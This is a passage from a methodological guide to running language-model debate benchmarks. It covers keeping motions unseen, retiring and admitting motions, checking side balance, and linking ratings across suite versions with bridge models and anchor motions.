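For a current ranking, this is a sensible way to allocate matchups, since extra motions add more information than repeat debates. If all 190 pairs debated every motion, 1,569 matchups would cover only eight motions, and the ranking could easily reflect the subjects that happened to be chosen.

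The thin coverage makes it hard to tell how two particular models differ on a given motion, or whether one of them does worse on economics than on ethics. The ratings also rely on every model getting a similar mix of motions. That assumption is reasonable if the pairings are random and all the models joined at the same time, but doubtful if some models join later and mostly debate recently added motions. The later models' ratings would then partly reflect those motions, and the standard rating formula has no term for the motion, so it couldn't separate that effect from debating ability.

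To check whether the models took the same test, the operator can list the average publication date of the motions each model has debated. If the newest models have a much later average than the oldest, their ratings don't come from the same test.

Adding debates, models or topics to a live benchmark can also change every rating on it, so anyone who cites a rating should give the date of the snapshot.

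### Writing a new set for each edition

Competition organisers often write a new list of motions for each competition, have every entrant debate all of them, and retire the list when the results come out. ForecastBench, which tests predictions about future events, needs new questions continually because the answers to the old ones become known.

Writing new motions for each event gives the fairest ranking of the entrants, provided the organisers keep the motions secret until the event. No model has read a debate on those exact motions, and all of them face the same list. The organisers also don't have to decide which old motions are still good.

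The drawback is that two editions share no motions. Suppose a model wins 60% of its debates against a certain opponent in one edition and 55% in the next. Neither model has changed, but the lead has fallen by about 36 rating points, and the organisers can't tell whether the new motions or chance caused it. If the models had also changed, the organisers couldn't separate that effect from the other two.

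This failure is easy to miss because each edition looks orderly by itself. The error comes later, when someone plots the winners of several editions as a single trend line. Organisers who expect this can include one or two unchanged models from earlier editions each time, as a minimum check on how much the test has changed.

### Running a frozen part beside a rolling part

For decades, educational testing has faced a conflict between measuring trends and keeping tests current. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its reading scores for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds fell sharply between 1984 and 1986. Such a large drop in two years was hard to believe, since nothing in schools or the population had changed nearly as fast.

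The assessment had reused many of its reading questions but changed their order, their timing and the material around them. In 1988, researchers gave one group of pupils the questions as they had appeared in 1984 and a comparable group the 1986 version. The second group did worse, and the difference explained much of the apparent decline. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who led the investigation, concluded that anyone measuring change should keep the measure the same, a rule testing specialists still repeat.

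The frozen part of a debate suite therefore has to include the procedure as well as the motions. If an operator keeps every motion but lengthens the turns from 100 words to 300, changes the judge's instructions, or lets the debaters search the web, the results may shift as they did in 1986.

NAEP's managers also needed a test that reflected what schools were currently teaching, so they run two. The long-term trend assessment tests pupils by age, using material that has changed little, and its results go back to 1971 for reading and 1973 for mathematics. The main assessment mostly tests pupils by school grade, and its designers revise the content from time to time.

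Both series show scores rising, but by different amounts. On the main assessment, the average mathematics score of fourth-graders rose 29 points, from 213 in 1990 to 242 in 2013. On the long-term assessment, the average for 9-year-olds rose 14 points, from 230 in 1990 to 244 in 2012. Points on the two aren't exactly equivalent, because the assessments differ in their scales, the pupils they test and the mathematics they cover. But a reader who saw only one series would get a very different impression of how much American children had improved, depending on which one it was.

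Both series are valid. The long-term assessment measures change in a fixed set of skills, so it will miss some of what pupils have gained if schools spend more time on other skills. The main assessment picks up more of those gains, but its own revisions may affect the trend. Even the long-term series eventually had to change. In 2004 its managers replaced outdated questions and ran the old and new versions side by side that year to link their results.

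A debate operator can copy this arrangement by keeping some motions unchanged to track trends and replacing the rest to produce current rankings. The two parts need separate scores. If the operator merges them into one rating, readers can't tell whether a newer model improved on the frozen motions, the new ones or both.

A gap between the two scores is harder to interpret than it was for NAEP, because exposure, differences in balance and knowledge of recent events can all affect it. Running both parts lets an operator detect the gap, which is impossible with only one, but doesn't settle what caused it.

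Splitting a suite also makes the estimates from each part less precise. Suppose the operator has 120 motions and runs two debates on each for every pair of models. If the models are about equally strong and the debates are independent, the full suite gives a 95% margin of error of about ±44 rating points. If the suite is split, the margin is about ±76 points for a frozen part with 40 motions and ±54 for a rolling part with 80.

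With a margin of 76 points, the frozen part can detect the large differences that sometimes separate model generations, but not the small ones between releases a few months apart. That may be acceptable, because trends matter mostly over longer periods. An operator who needs a more precise trend has to write more motions for the frozen part at the start, since adding them later would break the rule.

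### Keeping some motions private

Every option that uses new motions faces the same objection. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that developers quickly absorb newly released test items into their training data, so a refreshed benchmark is useful only briefly and never provides a stable baseline for tracking progress.

The objection is right about trends but matters much less for current rankings. A motion published in July 2026 can't have influenced Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data stops in June, even if every later model trains on that motion. To rank the models available at a given time, the operator needs motions newer than all their cutoffs, however soon those motions enter training data afterwards. But the same motions can't serve as an unexposed benchmark for models released a year later.

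An operator can answer the objection on trends by keeping the frozen motions, and the debates about them, private. Older and newer models can then debate the same motions without either having trained on them. LiveBench's one-month delay doesn't achieve this, because it protects only the most recent questions, which become public after a month while still in use.

Long-term secrecy also has drawbacks. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that private testing usually depends on a trusted organisation, which limits how often anyone can run the test and may put open-source developers at a disadvantage. Developers of commercial models rarely hand over their models, so the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and doing so may expose the questions.

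This risk is greater for debates than for exams. A debater receives the motion and, from the second turn onwards, the opponent's arguments. By the end, each debater's developer has processed almost the whole transcript on its servers, and if the judge is a commercial model, its developer has received the rest as well. An operator can pick services whose terms rule out training on customers' data but usually has no way to confirm that the developers comply.

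Jiang and colleagues warn that a software agent with internet access may look up the known fix instead of working it out. A debater with a search tool could likewise find published transcripts of a public motion. It would find none for a private motion, but its search would send the motion's wording to a search company. The private part of the suite should therefore run with search turned off, even if the rest allows it.

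Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can't see whether the private motions are balanced, or whether the operator dropped the ones on which a favoured model did badly. The operator can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list at the start. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one word of the text produces a different string. When the operator retires and publishes the motions, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed. Until then, an independent reader who has agreed to keep the motions confidential can check them for balance.

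Al-Lawati and colleagues instead propose publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The test's creators would release the internal numbers that a model computes while reading the text, rather than the text itself. This suits single questions with fixed answers, but not debates. Al-Lawati and colleagues themselves count conversations over several turns among the tests that fit poorly. Each new turn depends on what the opponent has just argued, so nobody can compute its numbers in advance.

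Keeping motions private protects only against exposure to the suite's own wording and transcripts. A newer model can still have an advantage because its training data includes more recent writing on the same subjects.

On balance, a private frozen part is the best available basis for long-term comparisons, provided the operator uses it sparingly. Every run sends the motions to more companies. Testing one leading model per developer, once per generation, would expose the motions far less than testing every minor release. The operator can rank minor releases on the public rolling part.

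### Matching the policy to the purpose

The table assumes that the operator swaps sides on every motion and reports the version or snapshot date with every result.

| What the operator wants to do | Suitable policy | What has to be true | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare judges, instructions or debate rules using the same models | Public frozen suite | Everything except the feature under study stays the same | The same side wins more and more motions, whichever model argues it |
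| Keep a current ranking with a steady supply of new motions | Partial replacement on a schedule | Someone can write and check new motions at every update | Unchanged models all shift in the same direction at an update |
| Rank models with very different training cutoffs | Growing dated bank | Enough motions are newer than the latest cutoff | Newer models have debated much newer motions than older ones |
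| Pick the best entrant in a single competition | New set for each edition | The motions stay secret until the event | Readers chart winners from different editions on one scale |
| Measure progress over several years | Private frozen suite | The procedure stays fixed, and few companies handle the motions | A model can complete sentences from a private transcript |
| Publish both a trend and a current ranking | Private frozen part beside a public rolling part | Each part is large enough to give a useful margin by itself | The two parts disagree by more than their margins |
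| Run a suite with no capacity to write more motions | Public frozen suite with a stated end date | Reports mark every model whose cutoff falls after publication | Only marked models are improving |

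## Retiring old motions and admitting new ones

Any suite that may change needs rules for retiring motions and admitting replacements. The operator should write those rules before looking at results, because someone who has seen the results can find a plausible reason to drop the motions on which a favoured model did badly.

### When to retire a motion

The thresholds below are suggestions, strict enough that chance alone will rarely meet them.

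| Reason to retire | Enough evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The law or the facts have changed | A dated statute, ruling or finding that settles the motion or removes the choice it describes | Reports that public opinion has moved |
| One side nearly always wins | The same side wins at least 37 of 40 side-swapped debates, under each of two judges | A lopsided result from one pair of models or one judge |
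| The text or transcripts have leaked | A copy outside the operator's control, or a model that completes a sentence from a private transcript | Web pages on the same subject |
| Models refuse it | A model declines or concedes one side in more than 2 of 20 attempts, even after a neutral rewording | A single refusal |
| It no longer separates models | Models rated at least 100 points higher win only about 50 of 100 debates | Close results between similarly rated models |

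A change in the facts can make a motion unfit for comparing two models long before the question is settled. Suppose a motion says that Panama should replace the US dollar with its own currency, and Panama passes a law preparing the switch. People could still debate the motion. But if the law passed between the two models' training cutoffs, the newer model's training data would cover it, while the older model would argue from outdated facts.

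For lopsided motions, 37 wins in 40 puts the side's true win rate between about 80% and 97% (a 95% Wilson interval, which suits extreme percentages). The reason for using a second judge comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, it gave 24 verdicts on each of 145 contested questions. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same stance, compared with about 58% if coin tosses had decided them.

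The paper attributes much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. Some of it may come from the questions, since two-thirds of the original pool came from a collection that includes moral dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer. With only one judge, an operator can't separate the two causes and might retire a debatable motion because of that judge's opinions.

The leak rule applies only to private motions, because a public motion is open to exposure from the day it appears. A leaked motion is still useful as an old motion in the comparison that estimates the effect of exposure.

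Refusals distort results however the operator scores them. If a refusal counts as a loss, the rating partly measures the developer's content policy. Excluding the debate leaves the side swap incomplete, because models usually refuse only one of the two sides.

The last rule needs more data than most suites collect. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates, but with only 40 debates on a motion, an operator couldn't reliably tell 64% from 50%. Lech Mazur's benchmark averages fewer than five debates per topic, which is too few to apply the rule to single topics.

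### How retirement changes the test

An operator who tests every motion for balance each year will also retire some fair ones. A blog post on tournament motions, *how to test whether motion was fair* (2012), points out that a test at the 5% significance level rejects about one fair motion in twenty. In a suite of 120 fair motions, that is about six a year. If each year's test uses new debates, about 27 of the 120 would fail at least once in five years.

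Retiring motions that really are lopsided also changes the ratings, because such motions shrink a stronger model's lead. If a quarter of a suite's motions give one side an advantage of 2 logits, replacing them with balanced ones raises the apparent lead from about 110 rating points to 129.

Retiring motions also changes the suite's mix of subjects. Lopsided motions are probably most common on questions where judges hold firm moral views, so retiring only those gradually turns the suite from a test of arguing about public controversies into one of arguing about technical policy. Retiring only the easy motions, on which weak models do nearly as well as strong ones, shifts the suite towards subjects that reward specialist knowledge.

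It is safer to retire most motions by age or at random, and to retire motions based on their results only in extreme cases. Each replacement should match the theme and question type of the motion it replaces.

### Three kinds of new motion

A new motion can reword an old controversy, attach a new policy proposal to one, or concern a controversy that has only just begun.

Rewording a motion does little to reduce exposure, because arguments learned for the old wording still work for the new one. The operator should therefore treat both wordings as one motion and keep the original date. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), which presents a benchmark built from newly published text, likewise notes that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean.

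A new proposal within an old controversy removes more of the advantage. One motion at the 2023 World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) was that the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, should introduce a common currency. Economists have argued about currency unions for decades, so any recent model knows the general case for and against, but a debater still has to work out how it applies to these four economies. Motions like this are the best kind for comparing generations because, when they are new, no model has read debates on them, and older and newer models have similar background knowledge.

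Using a new controversy almost completely removes exposure, but it gives the newer model a different advantage, which the next part of this section covers.

Operators could also invent a controversy that nobody has argued about. Stephen Llano (2014), in *Setting Motions*, criticises one such tournament motion, which proposed assigning people's first names at random at birth. Llano argues that without public discussion to draw on, debaters fall back on technical moves familiar from other debates. Invented controversies are useful for comparing models because the models have no existing arguments to recall, but Llano's objection still applies. These motions test how well a model applies stock principles to an unusual case, so operators should use few of them and report them as a separate type.

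### Recent events and evidence packs

Suppose a trade dispute begins in mid-2025 and ends in a treaty in November 2026. In December, an operator writes a motion on whether to ratify the treaty, to be debated by two models with training cutoffs of January 2025 and June 2026. Neither model's training data includes the motion or the treaty, but the newer model's data includes a year of coverage of the dispute, while the older model's includes none.

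If k is what a model gains from knowing the background, in logits, then for a motion that neither model has seen:

log-odds that the newer model wins = (a_new − a_old) + (k_new − k_old)

This has the same form as the exposure equation, so a gain of 0.3 logits again turns a true win rate of 55% into a measured 62%. If exposure to old motions adds the same amount, the newer model wins 62% on both old and new motions. The usual comparison then shows no gap, even though both results overstate the newer model's lead.

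The simplest protection is that a motion's controversy should be older than the earliest training cutoff among the models, and its wording should be newer than the latest cutoff. A new proposal about an old controversy can meet both conditions, while a motion about last month's news fails the first.

A second option is to measure the background knowledge directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends that when a test requires world knowledge it isn't meant to measure, that knowledge should be tested first and the scores adjusted. For debate, the adjustment is hard because no established formula converts a quiz score into a chance of winning. It is easier to ask each model ten factual questions about a motion's background and leave the motion out of comparisons in which the older model does much worse on the questions.

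The third option is an evidence pack, a fixed set of documents given to both debaters and the judge. It gives the older model facts it could not have learned in training. It also fixes the factual basis of the motion, so a later change in the law matters less.

But supplying facts may not be enough, as Llano argues about the information slides that tournaments show before a debate. At one event in Vienna, the organisers played a video about British bombing of German cities and then set a motion on whether British schools should teach that the country had committed war crimes. Llano says the debaters had no sense of why people disagreed about this, so they used the video's facts to support general arguments about rights and education. An evidence pack should therefore include the main positions in the dispute as well as the facts, although debaters then no longer have to find those arguments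 themselves.

A debate with a pack therefore measures a different ability. A debater without one has to recall relevant facts, think of arguments and answer an opponent. Providing a pack makes recall less important and puts more weight on reading a long document, choosing evidence from it and quoting it accurately. Newer models may be better at that too. The operator should report results with and without packs separately.

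An operator can check whether a pack removes the recent-knowledge bias by running the same two models on the same recent motions with and without the pack. If the newer model's win rate drops from 62% to 55%, the pack may have removed the bias. Confirming a drop of that size takes nearly 400 independent debates in each condition. The operator also needs to test packs on old controversies as a control, because a pack might help a weaker model on any subject. If packs shrink the newer model's lead just as much on those motions, missing background doesn't explain the drop.

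### How tournaments keep motions unseen and measure balance

Organisers of human debating tournaments have long had to set motions that nobody has prepared for and that either side can win. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) uses some motions that teams prepare in advance and others they hear shortly before the debate. The *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) restrict who sees the second kind and when. The panel that writes these motions sends the list to two advisers at least four weeks ahead, who can ask the panel to reconsider the wording or subject. The host needn't receive the final list until the day before the debates start. The list includes a spare, and the host assigns motions to the preliminary rounds at random. Teams have one hour to prepare, without phones or computers.

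A suite operator can copy most of this by using few readers, releasing the motions late, keeping spares and assigning motions at random. Random assignment is especially useful for a rolling suite. If the operator writes 60 motions together, keeps them private, randomly picks 30 for this version and saves the rest for the next, the two groups should have about the same average difficulty and balance.

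Even experienced organisers often misjudge balance. Each WUDC debate has four teams, two on each side, which earn from 3 points for first place to 0 for last, so the average is 1.5. WUDC's *Motion Statistics* for 2023 give the results of 64 debates on each of nine preliminary motions. On a motion about power passing from dominant political parties in some developing countries, the proposing teams averaged 1.48 points and the opposing teams 1.52. On a motion about whether friendlier ties with China were in Taiwan's interests, the averages were 1.08 and 1.92.

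If a motion is fair, the proposing teams' average over 64 debates should fall between about 1.34 and 1.66 95% of the time. The averages for four of the nine motions fell outside that range, and all four favoured the opposition.

*The 'Fairness Principle' in Debating* (Gemma Buckley and Josh Taylor, 2014) suggests why this happens. The people who set motions are usually excellent debaters, and they discuss each motion for days or weeks. They can forget that a case they found in that time may be nearly impossible to find in 15 minutes. By analogy, an operator shouldn't rely on a strong model's opinion that a motion is balanced, especially if weaker models will also debate it.

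Tournament software can check a motion's balance, but its labels are easy to misread. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describe a chi-squared test, which measures how far the two sides' wins depart from an even split. The software runs the test at several significance levels and grades the motion by the strictest one it fails. In WSDC's *Motion Statistics* for 2025, a motion with 16 wins for one side and 12 for the other is labelled "imbalanced at 50% level". This label is very weak evidence of a problem, because a fair motion would produce a split at least that uneven roughly half the time.

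Some tournaments let each team veto a topic before the debate, and these vetoes give a second measure of balance. In Edudrift's *Motion Statistics*, the affirmative side won seven of nine debates on single-sex schools, too few debates for the software to determine whether the topic was balanced. But all 16 vetoes of the topic came from opposing teams.

An operator could similarly ask models which side they would rather argue, but the answers would be hard to interpret. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models usually chose the side they agreed with, but they often switched when a description of the judge suggested disagreement with that side. Their choices therefore reflect their own views and their guesses about the judge, not only how easy each side is to argue.

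### Admitting a motion step by step

1. Write a specification. Divide the suite by theme, such as economics or medicine, and by type of question, and decide how many motions each combination needs. WUDC's 2023 motions suggest three types: whether someone should adopt a policy, whether something does more harm than good, and whether a choice serves a particular country's or person's interests. Without a specification, the suite fills up with whatever is easiest to find. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed had picked at least some of their items for convenience.

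2. Draft two or three candidates for every place. For each, the drafter lists five distinct arguments per side and notes where people have made them in public. This adapts the "Five Arguments" test that, according to Llano, many tournament organisers use to look for side bias. If language models help with the drafting, they should come from several developers, in case a model writes motions that suit its own style of argument.

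3. Search for duplicates, both in the suite's own history and on the web. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their benchmark with MinHash, a method that compares short numerical signatures of texts. It catches shared wording but not shared meaning, so a person should also read the closest matches. A practical test is whether a speech written for one motion would work for the other with only the names changed.

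4. Stamp each motion with three dates: when the controversy became widely known, when the drafter wrote the wording, and when anyone outside the team first received it. The first date helps to detect recent-knowledge bias, and the other two help to detect exposure.

5. Run a pilot with side swaps, using pairs of similarly rated models from several developers and from both older and newer generations. If the debaters speak in turn, the pilot should also alternate who opens. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. If the opposing side always spoke second, the pilot would record that advantage as a fault in the motion. For private motions, it is safer to start with open-weight models on the operator's own computers.

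6. Check the side balance, with its margin of error.

7. Fix the final wording, including definitions of any ambiguous terms, and give the same text to both debaters and the judge. Any later change of wording calls for a new pilot. The pilot debates shouldn't count towards ratings, because the operator used them to choose the motions.

### A balance check on one motion

Suppose the candidate motion is "Cities should charge more to park heavier cars". Ten pairs of models each debate it twice, swapping sides, for 20 debates. The operator has decided to reject any motion on which one side wins 16 or more.

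If the debates are independent, this rule rejects only about 1% of balanced motions. It rejects about 92% of badly lopsided motions, which give one side an advantage of 2 logits, but only 63% of moderately lopsided ones, where the easier side wins 80% of the time.

The supporting side wins 13 of the 20, so the motion passes. The operator runs ten more pairs, and the total becomes 26 wins in 40, or 65%. The standard error is

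√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.075

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 80%. The chi-squared statistic is (26 − 14)²/40 = 3.6, just below the 5% threshold of 3.84. The pilot hasn't shown that the motion is unbalanced, but it hasn't shown that it is balanced either.

How much this matters depends on how far an imbalance would distort the ratings. If the supporting side's true win rate is 65%, a model with a real lead of 129 points will show a lead of about 117 on this motion, which is tolerable. If the true rate is 80%, the lead will shrink to 84, which is too large a distortion, at least if many motions share it.

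Narrowing the margin of error to ten percentage points either way would take about 96 debates per motion, or nearly 2,900 for 30 new motions. Few operators can run that many for a pilot. A sensible compromise is to admit this motion and keep counting each side's wins as regular debates accumulate.

### Why balance has to be measured again for each generation

A motion that was balanced for last year's models may not be balanced for this year's, because the models' own views affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured the views of GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions by asking each question five times and taking each model's most common answer. The study kept only the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed when the question was reworded. In the debates that followed, all four models earned higher ratings when arguing for their own view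 than when arguing against it.

Models may argue better for what they believe. But if the models and the judge tend to share opinions, the models' preferred side would also win because the judge agreed with it or because it was easier to defend. This second explanation better fits another of the paper's results, in which GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model and rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Under either explanation, a motion's balance depends on the debaters and the judge.

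A motion that was balanced when models disagreed about it can become lopsided if the next generation shares one opinion. Suppose arguing for one's own view is worth 0.5 logits compared with arguing against it. If two equally strong models disagree about the motion, both argue for their own view in one debate and against it when they swap sides, so neither side has an advantage. If both agree with the motion, the supporting side gains 0.5 logits and wins 62% of the time.

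Side swaps keep this drift from automatically favouring newer models, but it still shrinks the measured leads of stronger ones.

The regular debates already provide the data to check this. The operator should count each side's wins on each motion separately for each generation, and start a new count whenever the judge changes. At first, the operator will be able to detect only large shifts. With 40 debates per generation on a roughly balanced motion, the difference between two generations has to reach about 22 percentage points before it can be distinguished from chance.

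Asking each new model for its view on every motion, several times and in different wordings, gives an early warning with less effort. If last year's models were divided on a motion and this year's nearly all agree, that motion should go back to the pilot stage first.

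## Connecting results from different versions

If one model has debated only on version 1 of a suite and another only on version 2, how an operator can compare them depends on the kind of score the suite reports.

In head-to-head debates, a motion that is hard to argue well is hard for both debaters. If it lowers everyone's performance by d logits, d drops out of the log-odds:

(a_i − d) − (a_j − d) = a_i − a_j

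Version 2 can therefore be much harder than version 1 without changing any model's expected win rate. A bridge model gives the two models the common opponent they lack.

Judge scores are not relative to an opponent, so they depend on the difficulty of the motion as well as the skill of the debater. If speeches average 62 out of 100 on version 1 and 58 on version 2, the debaters may be worse or the motions harder. Judge accuracy has the same problem. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives different students different but overlapping sets of questions. OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) therefore rules out reporting results as numbers of correct answers. To connect judge scores or accuracy across versions, an operator also needs anchor motions, which stay unchanged from one version to the next.

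### Comparing two models through a bridge

Suppose the older model leads the bridge model by 80 rating points on version 1, with a standard error of 20. The newer model leads the same bridge model by 150 points on version 2, with a standard error of 25. The newer model's lead over the older one is the difference:

150 − 80 = 70 points

The two leads come from separate debates, so their errors are independent and combine as

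√(20² + 25²) = 32 points

The 95% interval runs from 7 to 133 points. The newer model is probably stronger, but the improvement could be from negligible to nearly twice the estimate.

Standard errors of 20 and 25 correspond to about 320 and 230 independent debates. If the older and newer models had instead debated each other 550 times, the standard error of the gap would have been about 15, less than half that of the bridged estimate. An operator who can still run the older model should therefore run it directly on version 2, and use a bridge only when the developer has withdrawn the model or rerunning it costs too much.

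The operator can put the debates from both versions into one Bradley–Terry fit instead of subtracting by hand. This uses every bridge model at once and gives more weight to those with more debates. But the fit gives each model a single strength for both versions, which can hide that a bridge model did well on one and badly on the other, so it helps to calculate the answer separately for each bridge model first.

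### Chains of bridge models

After several updates, there may be no model that has run on both the first version and the latest. The operator then has to build a chain, in which one bridge model connects versions 1 and 2, another connects versions 2 and 3, and so on. Each version adds one more measured gap. If every gap has a standard error of 20 points, the error of the whole comparison is 20 times the square root of the number of versions:

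| Versions in the chain | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | ±55 |
| 3 | 35 | ±68 |
| 5 | 45 | ±88 |
| 10 | 63 | ±124 |

Keeping the same bridge model throughout avoids this growth, because the comparison then needs only two gaps, however many versions lie in between. But newer models eventually become much stronger than the bridge. A model 400 points ahead wins 91% of its debates against the bridge, and measuring its lead takes about three times as many debates as measuring a gap between equally strong models. At 600 points, it takes about eight times as many. A sensible compromise is to add a stronger bridge model before the newest models are 400 points ahead of the old one, and to run both bridges on at least one version.

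Changes in the pace of progress are harder to measure than progress itself. To find out whether models improved less from version 2 to version 3 than from version 1 to version 2, the operator subtracts one gain from the other. An error in the version 2 result makes one gain too large and the other too small, so it counts twice in the difference. OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) gives the example of Greece, whose average mathematics score went from 445 in 2003 to 459 in 2006 and 466 in 2009. The gain halved, from 14 points to 7, but the 7-point difference between the gains had a standard error of 8.3, so the figures are no evidence of a slowdown.

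### When the bridge model's strength changes

This comparison assumes that the bridge model is equally strong on both versions. Suppose version 2 has many more motions about economics, and the bridge model argues economics unusually well, which makes it 50 points stronger there than on version 1. The newer model's lead of 150 points would have been 200 against the bridge model at its usual strength, so the newer model's real lead over the older model is 120 points, not 70. The standard error of 32 doesn't account for this bias, and running more debates would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

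Exposure can cause the opposite error. If the bridge model trained on version 1's motions but was released before version 2, it will be stronger on version 1. This makes the older model's lead over the bridge model look too small, and the newer model's lead over the older one look too large. A bridge model should therefore have a training cutoff before version 1's release, unless the motions are private.

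A change of judge can also alter a bridge model's strength. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game in which language models vote one another out and the eliminated players choose the winner. When the finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. Murphy notes that this preference undermines the rating method, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. If debate judges have a similar preference, a bridge model would lose an advantage when the operator replaced a judge from its own developer with a judge from another developer.

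Using several bridge models from different developers reveals such problems. Suppose three bridge models give estimates of −10, 70 and 150 points for the newer model's lead, each with a standard error of 32. The average is still 70, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 80, far more than chance would usually produce. The standard error of the average is then about 80/√3 = 46 points, rather than the 18 calculated from the debate counts alone. With a single bridge model, the operator would have seen only one of these estimates and had no reason to doubt it.

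The bridge models can also debate each other on both versions. If one leads another by 30 points on version 1 and by 90 on version 2, either at least one of them has changed in strength or version 2 widens the gaps between all models.

One-sided motions have the opposite effect and shrink every gap. A general way to allow for this comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The benchmarks are connected because many models have taken several of them. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

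score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula. The slope α measures how strongly a difference in capability affects scores on that benchmark. Like debate ratings, the scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They also left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the other results.

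In a head-to-head debate, the difficulty cancels and the log-odds become α_v (a_i − a_j), where each version has its own slope α_v. Two bridge models of different strength are enough to estimate the slope. If one leads the other by 100 points on version 1 but only 80 on version 2, multiplying version 2's gaps by 1.25 puts them on version 1's scale. In the worked example, the newer model's 150 points become about 188, and its lead over the older model rises from 70 to 108.

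The correction is very uncertain. If the gaps of 100 and 80 each have a standard error of 20, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about one-half to two. Keeping the share of one-sided motions similar across versions is better than correcting for differences later.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capability. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. A bridge model that was similarly stronger on some kinds of motion than others would distort a comparison whenever the mix of motions changed.

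### Stored debates and stable ratings

An operator can add a new model without rerunning every old one. Cao and Zhao propose keeping the debates among their eleven reference models and having each new model debate only a selection of them, in both roles. A program then fits the ratings to the stored and new debates together. Murphy's tournament also keeps the games of models that have left the pool, so those games still help to rank the other models.

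Cao and Zhao suggest choosing a new model's opponents by a form of binary search. The new model first debates a reference model from the middle of the ranking, then a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses. With eleven reference models, it faces at most four opponents instead of eleven. The search depends on the ranking being consistent, and across 55 pairs of models, Cao and Zhao found only one small case in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

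Even with a consistent ranking, the search can go the wrong way when two models are closely matched. A model that should win 55% of its debates against an opponent will win fewer than half of 100 debates about 13% of the time. The search can find a new model's neighbours in the ranking with relatively few debates, but the operator should then run more debates against those neighbours.

Stored debates also apply only to the motions, rules and judge used in them. When an operator replaces 30 motions, the archive has no debates by the reference models on the new ones. At least some of these models have to debate the new motions before their results can connect the two versions.

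When Cao and Zhao added one model, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0. Its rating under TrueSkill, the method they chose instead, fell from 492.0 to 489.4.

Most of the change in the Bradley–Terry ratings comes from the choice of base. The ratings average 1500 before and after the addition. The new model entered at 1244, which is 256 points below that average, so the other eleven had to rise by an average of about 23 points to offset it. Nine of them rose by 23 or 24. If the average of the eleven reference models is held at 1500 instead, DeepSeek V3 falls by about 5 points, the original Llama rises by about 5, and no other reference model's rating moves by more than 1.

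The gap between two models doesn't depend on the base, so it is a fairer test of stability:

| | Before | After | Change | Change as a share of the range from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bradley–Terry | 82 | 77 | −5 | 0.5% |
| The same lead, TrueSkill | 23.9 | 21.2 | −2.7 | 1.3% |

Relative to the range of scores in each system, DeepSeek V3's lead changed more than twice as much under TrueSkill as under Bradley–Terry. The TrueSkill change is smaller in points only because its scale is more compressed. The eleven reference models span 210 points under TrueSkill and 948 under Bradley–Terry.

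TrueSkill ratings stay at a steady level mainly because of the prior, an assumption about each model's strength before it has debated. Every model starts from the same default rating with high uncertainty, and its results then move that rating up or down. A weak newcomer therefore doesn't push everyone else's rating up. This steadiness is convenient for readers, but it isn't evidence that the ratings are more accurate.

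A prior can keep a rating steady even when there is almost no evidence for it. Murphy also uses a prior, which gives every model an expected skill of 1 before its first game. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played, but its estimated skill is still 0.89. This ranks it 20th of 49 models, just ahead of a Gemini model that won 28 of its 281 games. The 95% interval, from 0.02 to 3.35, shows how uncertain an estimate based on one game is, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would miss this.

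To compare the accuracy of two rating methods, an operator can set aside a tenth of the debates, fit both methods to the rest, and see which better predicts the winners of the debates set aside. Holding the average rating of a fixed group of reference models constant keeps Bradley–Terry ratings nearly as stable as Cao and Zhao wanted, so stability doesn't require a different method.

### Anchor motions and link error

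Suppose a judge scores speeches from 0 to 100, and on the 90 motions that versions 1 and 2 share, version 1's models averaged 62 and version 2's averaged 68. The simplest interpretation is that the newer models argue 6 points better. PISA's statisticians use the same logic. They estimate each question's difficulty from the new data, shift the new scale until the shared questions have the same average difficulty as before, and apply that shift to every student's score.

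The average hides a lot of variation. Scores might rise by 20 points on a motion about nuclear power and fall by 5 on one about inheritance tax. If the operator had kept a different set of motions, the average shift would have come out differently. Link error measures this uncertainty:

link error = standard deviation of the per-motion shifts / √(number of anchors)

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 12 points, 90 anchors give a link error of 12/√90 = 1.3 points and 10 anchors give 12/√10 = 3.8 points. The 95% margins are about ±2.5 and ±7.4 points, so a 6-point improvement is clear with 90 anchors but could be chance with 10.

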